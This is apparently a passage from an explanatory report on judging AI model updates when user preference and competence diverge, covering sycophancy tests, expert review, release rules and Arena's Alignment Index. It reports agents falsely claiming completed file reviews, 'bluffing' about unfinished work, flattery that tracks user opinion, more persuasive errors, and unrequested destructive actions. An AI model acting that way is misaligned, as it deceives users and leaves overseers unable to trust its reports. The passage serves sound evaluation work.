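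An average can also hide harm to a minority. If an update raises satisfaction by two points in 95% of conversations and lowers it by 20 points in the other 5%, the average still rises by 0.9 points. The team should choose in advance which categories of conversation to compare, because about one in 20 will show a significant difference by chance. Each category also needs enough votes; with 400, the margin of error is about five points either way.

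Next, experts should check a sample of the answers voters preferred and the ones they rejected, without knowing which were which. The team needs the error rate for both groups, since one rate means little without the other. If 15% of the preferred answers contain a serious error but only 6% of the rejected ones do, voters are choosing the less accurate answers. The experts need clear instructions about what to look for, including flattery and unsupported confidence.

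For agent work, developers also need the record of what the agent did, because its final summary may be wrong. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files in which the researchers had planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap, so about 55% of all runs ended with a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. A user who saw only the report would have had little reason to give it a low rating.

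The team should also test whether the model's answers change with the user's opinion. It can ask each question three ways: with no opinion stated, with the user leaning towards the right answer, and with the user leaning towards a wrong one. Here is an invented result.

| Share of correct answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion stated | 80% | 80% |
| User leans towards the right answer | 95% | 84% |
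| User leans towards a wrong answer | 55% | 76% |

These models would score as equally accurate on an ordinary benchmark, where the questions include no opinion. The middle row helps catch a model that has learned to contradict everybody. For questions without a right answer, the team can present the same essay once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, then compare the feedback.

Such prompts shouldn't all come from the developer's own staff. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that prepared prompts can be narrow, differ from real use or be easy for a model to recognise as tests. Real conversations are a useful supplement, especially long ones and those where the assistant remembers something about the user.

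The slowest check is whether users are still satisfied later. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A team can ask users a week later whether the advice worked, or check whether accepted code is still in the project. A launch can rarely wait months for this data, so the practical solution is to release the model to a small share of users and keep the old version ready. Later ratings won't reveal harm that users haven't noticed, so they can't replace the expert review.

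### Four patterns and what to do about them

The right decision depends on how the new model compares with the one it would replace. The rules in the table are a judgement based on the evidence so far, since nobody has tested them in real launches.

| Change from the old model | Release if | Repair if | Refuse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking up, competence flat | People find the answers clearer or more useful, and errors are no more persuasive | The gain comes mostly from padding, or from taking the user's side | Users accept more wrong answers on serious matters |
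| Liking up, competence down | The loss comes from a faulty test or affects work the product doesn't do | The lost skill matters and further training can restore it | Users would rely on the weaker skill and couldn't see the errors |
| Competence up, liking down | People mainly dislike being corrected | They dislike the tone, the layout or the wait | They can't understand or apply the better answers |
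| Both up, with an expert warning | A test aimed at the warning finds nothing serious | The test finds a limited fault | The fault could cause serious harm, or nobody has tested for it yet |

When users like a new version more but its benchmark scores stay flat, the team should first check that competence really is flat. If each version solves 290 of 500 tasks, and the two are tested on separate sets of tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, enough to hide a real loss. Testing both versions on the same tasks can reduce that margin. It falls to about 2.5 points if their results differ on only 40 tasks, with each version solving 20 that the other fails.

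If users really do like a new model more, that is a good reason to release it, even if its test scores don't change. They may be getting clearer explanations or fewer needless refusals. But Wen and colleagues' experiment produced trained models whose errors had become more persuasive, and those models would also have shown higher user preference without better test scores. The developer can use expert review to tell the two cases apart. If the new version's errors are just as common but harder to notice, the team should retrain it with a reward for correctness.

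When task scores fall, part of the drop may come from the test, as with the missing last lines in RSI Arena. An engineer can check for this in an hour by reading 50 failed answers. If the model has in fact become less capable, the team can put more tasks with checkable answers back into training, or move mathematics out of the preference stage, as NVIDIA did.

The company with models A and B might also use A for conversation and B for software. It would then not have to choose between them, but it would need a reliable way to send each request to the right model, and GPT-5's system for this failed on launch day. A companion app could reasonably accept slightly worse programming. A health service should refuse a model that gives worse medical advice, however much people enjoy talking to it, because patients would struggle to notice the difference.

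When a new model is more competent but users like it less, the team can separate conversations in which the user was right from those in which the user was mistaken. If the new model loses votes only when it corrects a false belief, the lower approval is the result of honesty, and the developer should accept it while making the corrections as tactful as possible. If the model loses votes in both groups, something else is wrong. The team could then rewrite a sample of its answers in the old model's style, keep the facts the same, and repeat the comparison. If the votes recover, the problem is presentation.

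OpenAI faced a similar pattern with GPT-5 and fixed the tone after launch. It could have avoided some of the anger by keeping GPT-4o available from the start, since people who have built their work or habits around a model need time to change. But a better test score is not enough if people can't use the answers, as in Bean and colleagues' medical study.

The GPT-4o update belongs in the last row, since the measures looked good and some experts were uneasy. To see how seriously a team should take such a warning, suppose that ten in every 100 updates have a serious fault in behaviour, and that experts are uneasy about six of those ten and 18 of the 90 sound updates. Six of the 24 updates that worry experts then have a serious fault, so the chance of one after a warning is 25%, up from 10%. A good A/B result doesn't lower that figure if the likely fault is one that users enjoy.

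The 25% depends on these invented rates, but it shows why an uncertain warning can justify a delay. Three out of four delays would prove unnecessary, and each would make users wait a few more days for a modest improvement. The fourth would prevent another failure like GPT-4o's. Automated measures can give the same kind of warning, as when Meta's two reward models gave conflicting results for version 12 of its social chatbot.

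The experts shouldn't have a permanent veto, though. They can be wrong, as the forecasters in METR's trial were, and some testers will dislike any change of tone. A fair rule would let a tester stop the launch for a fixed time, perhaps a week, and require the team to build a test of the specific concern in that time. The team should decide what result would block the release before it sees the results.

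### Arena's Alignment Index

A developer that wants to launch has reasons to interpret an ambiguous test generously, so an outside measurement is valuable. In October 2026, Arena added an alignment ranking based on how agents behave in real sessions. It covers three faults:

- taking actions the user did not ask for, such as deleting a folder during a request to rename a file;
- attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source;
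- claiming to have finished work that is incomplete, which Arena calls deceptive completion.

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Ranks alone are little evidence of safety because they don't show the size of the gaps between models. If the best model makes a false claim in 1.0% of sessions and the ninth in 1.3%, a user would hardly notice, but a gap between 1% and 10% should change a buyer's decision.

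Arena describes its use of such sessions most fully for its main agent leaderboard. People bring their own work, and the site randomly chooses the model that runs the agent. For each measure, the model's score is

net improvement = average result with this model − average result across all models.

If users confirm success in 72% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 65%, that model's net improvement is seven percentage points. Random assignment matters because people might otherwise give their hardest tasks to the model they trust most, making it look worse than it is. Arena also collected data on 160,480 agent tasks in one week.

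The original version of this leaderboard averaged five measures. Three depend on users: whether they mark the task as a success, whether they praise more often than they complain, and whether they accept the agent's corrections. The other two come from the computer: how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command and whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. So the leaderboard combines preference and task signals, and it has the weakness of preference signals, because a user who believes a false claim of completion may well approve the work.

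Arena's staff found that agents sometimes hid unfinished work, a habit the staff call "bluffing". They call it "bluster" when an agent disagrees firmly with the user and then gives way under pressure. An index that measures false claims can therefore correct a ranking based on user approval, provided that its graders check the agent's actions and don't rely on the user's reaction.

The rate of such faults depends heavily on how they are defined. Arena calls bluffing rare. Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of real coding sessions, while Tosato found misleading reports in 55% of experimental runs. But Tosato counted any undisclosed gap in a file review, however minor, and chose tasks in which gaps were likely. Neither figure is wrong, so a developer should find out what a safety index counts as a fault before using it to approve a release.

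Arena also has a conflict of interest. It calls itself a neutral third party, but since September 2025 it has sold detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, including companies whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion. This does not show that Arena favours its customers, and its ranking would soon lose its commercial value if buyers stopped trusting it. Still, outsiders would have more reason to trust the index if independent researchers could check a random sample of the sessions behind it, including sessions that the graders had passed.

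Developers can also get an outside opinion before a launch, since Arena lets them test unreleased models under anonymous labels. But choosing the version with the best alignment score carries the same risk as Meta's private testing before Llama 4. A team that chooses this way needs a separate check, such as having its own experts read full session records, to decide whether the winner is fit to release.
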